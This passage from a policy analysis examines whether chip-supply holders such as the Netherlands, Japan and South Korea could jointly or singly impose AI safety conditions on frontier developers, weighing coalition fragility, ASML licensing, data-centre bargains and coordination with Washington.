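The full group would be fragile. If each of the five holders independently had a 90 per cent chance of staying for two years, the chance of all five staying would be 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. In practice, one departure would make others more likely. But the group would not need every member, because a single holder can stop production. If Japan left, Taiwan still could not get a new EUV machine without Dutch consent. The remaining holders would have one fewer member to share the retaliation, and any gap the departing member had closed would reopen.

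The plan's proponents answer that members could agree on heavy penalties for leaving. They concede that penalties would not be enough without real conviction, but argue that a government would be hard to buy off if it believed that even a well-controlled American superintelligence would end its country's independence. Very few governments seem to believe that today. The reply also makes the argument depend on persuading governments rather than on chokepoints, since a government with that conviction would accept losses that no treaty penalty could force on it.

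Critics also object that a superpower a few years from a decisive lead would put up with enormous economic losses to reach it. The proponents largely accept this, which is why their plan includes embargoes and self-defence. They hope that economic measures would at least slow the leading programmes long enough for middle powers to organise a military deterrent. Withholding lithography machines would work too slowly for this and would leave existing data centres running. Withholding South Korean memory would work faster, but it would affect only chips that TSMC had not yet finished.

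Leicht also objects more broadly to this kind of advocacy. He says that safety campaigners in the United States already have to deny wanting to import European rules, and that publicly planning to constrain America from abroad makes any treaty harder to get. He adds that middle-power governments distrust people who want them to use scarce influence on a global mission. He would rather see campaigners help these countries defend themselves against misuse of AI and share in its economic gains. He offers no data on the damage to reputations, so that claim rests on his experience of the policy world. His point about national interest is better supported, since the Dutch have spent 2026 defending ASML's sales.

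Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have "real leverage", but says using it to halt AI development would be economically suicidal. In *The Moonshot* he proposes that if Washington tried to block chip sales to the allied AI project, its members would withhold EUV machines, materials and perhaps memory until the sales resumed. He thinks this "coercion shield" has better odds than most threats involving ASML because the demand is modest and Nvidia would lobby for it. A demand for reports on training runs is also modest, but Nvidia would gain nothing from supporting it.

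In *The Future's Not Set*, a Substack reply to *The Moonshot*, guywj argues that middle powers should try using their pooled supplies to secure access to American models before spending 500 billion dollars on a model of their own. The coalition might break up in the same way, but the failure would cost far less. Every member wants access for its own voters, so this kind of coalition has a better chance of forming than one about safety. A group that formed for access could add a safety term later, though it would then be asking for two things in return for the same supplies.

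Washington may act against a coalition before one forms. Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Germany have all joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain pact. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* describes it as a non-binding declaration. But Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports a draft State Department letter saying that members cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The letter was aimed at a Chinese-led organisation, and it is not clear whether the department sent it, but its wording would easily cover a joint safety condition on American AI companies.

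There is probably no more than a 3 per cent chance that at least three of the five holders will impose a joint safety condition before 2030 and keep it for two years against American opposition. A serious AI accident would raise that chance, and more orders like the one that cut off Anthropic's models in June might too.

### Smaller steps for a single holder

The Dutch government could ask ASML to adopt safety terms voluntarily. ASML could put the same terms in its contracts with every customer, covering Intel's factories in Oregon as well as TSMC's in Taiwan, which a Dutch licence cannot do. But its best customers would dislike the terms, and guywj points out in *The Limits of Leverage* that ASML's technical lead depends on working closely with them. guywj also notes that Western governments have no established way of enlisting their leading companies in this sort of diplomacy. EU competition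 law also restricts a dominant supplier from imposing obligations unrelated to the goods it sells. ASML might agree to something much lighter, such as asking chipmakers to confirm that their largest AI customers publish a safety policy.

Conditions on data centres in the Netherlands would have far better reach, because a Dutch authority could deal directly with the company running the chips and the developer renting them, rather than through a chain of contracts. But it would have to present the terms as part of a bargain over land, electricity or public money, because the EU's AI Act limits the extra rules that member states can impose on AI developers. A developer could also build elsewhere, and the Netherlands is short of grid capacity.

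Leicht suggests a similar bargain in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, though he wants access to models in return. He thinks a country that could offer a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years could probably get a developer to promise its market the same models as American customers. By his own figures for the cost of a frontier project, a gigawatt would run roughly half a million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, enough for a very large training run. A host country could also ask for outside testing, at least of models trained or run on its territory. He prefers contracts with developers to deals with Washington, partly because a company with billions invested abroad has a reason to lobby against American restrictions. He cites as a warning Britain's technology deal with the United States, which ran into trouble when American negotiators brought food safety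 standards into the talks.

A condition negotiated with Washington would be the most powerful of these options, since American export rules already cover the AI chips that TSMC makes. If both governments wanted developers to report large training runs, the United States could attach the requirement to the chips and the Dutch could attach it to the machines. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that democracies share AI safety research and adopt common standards for transparency and incident reporting. Those recommendations would be a natural starting point. The Dutch could offer closer cooperation on servicing machines in China, which American officials have wanted for years.

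The drawback is that Washington would have to support the condition and could later drop it, as it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule days before companies had to comply. The Dutch could reduce that risk by writing the agreed terms into their own licences for Taiwan. An American administration that lost interest would then have to object to a requirement that its own companies were already meeting.
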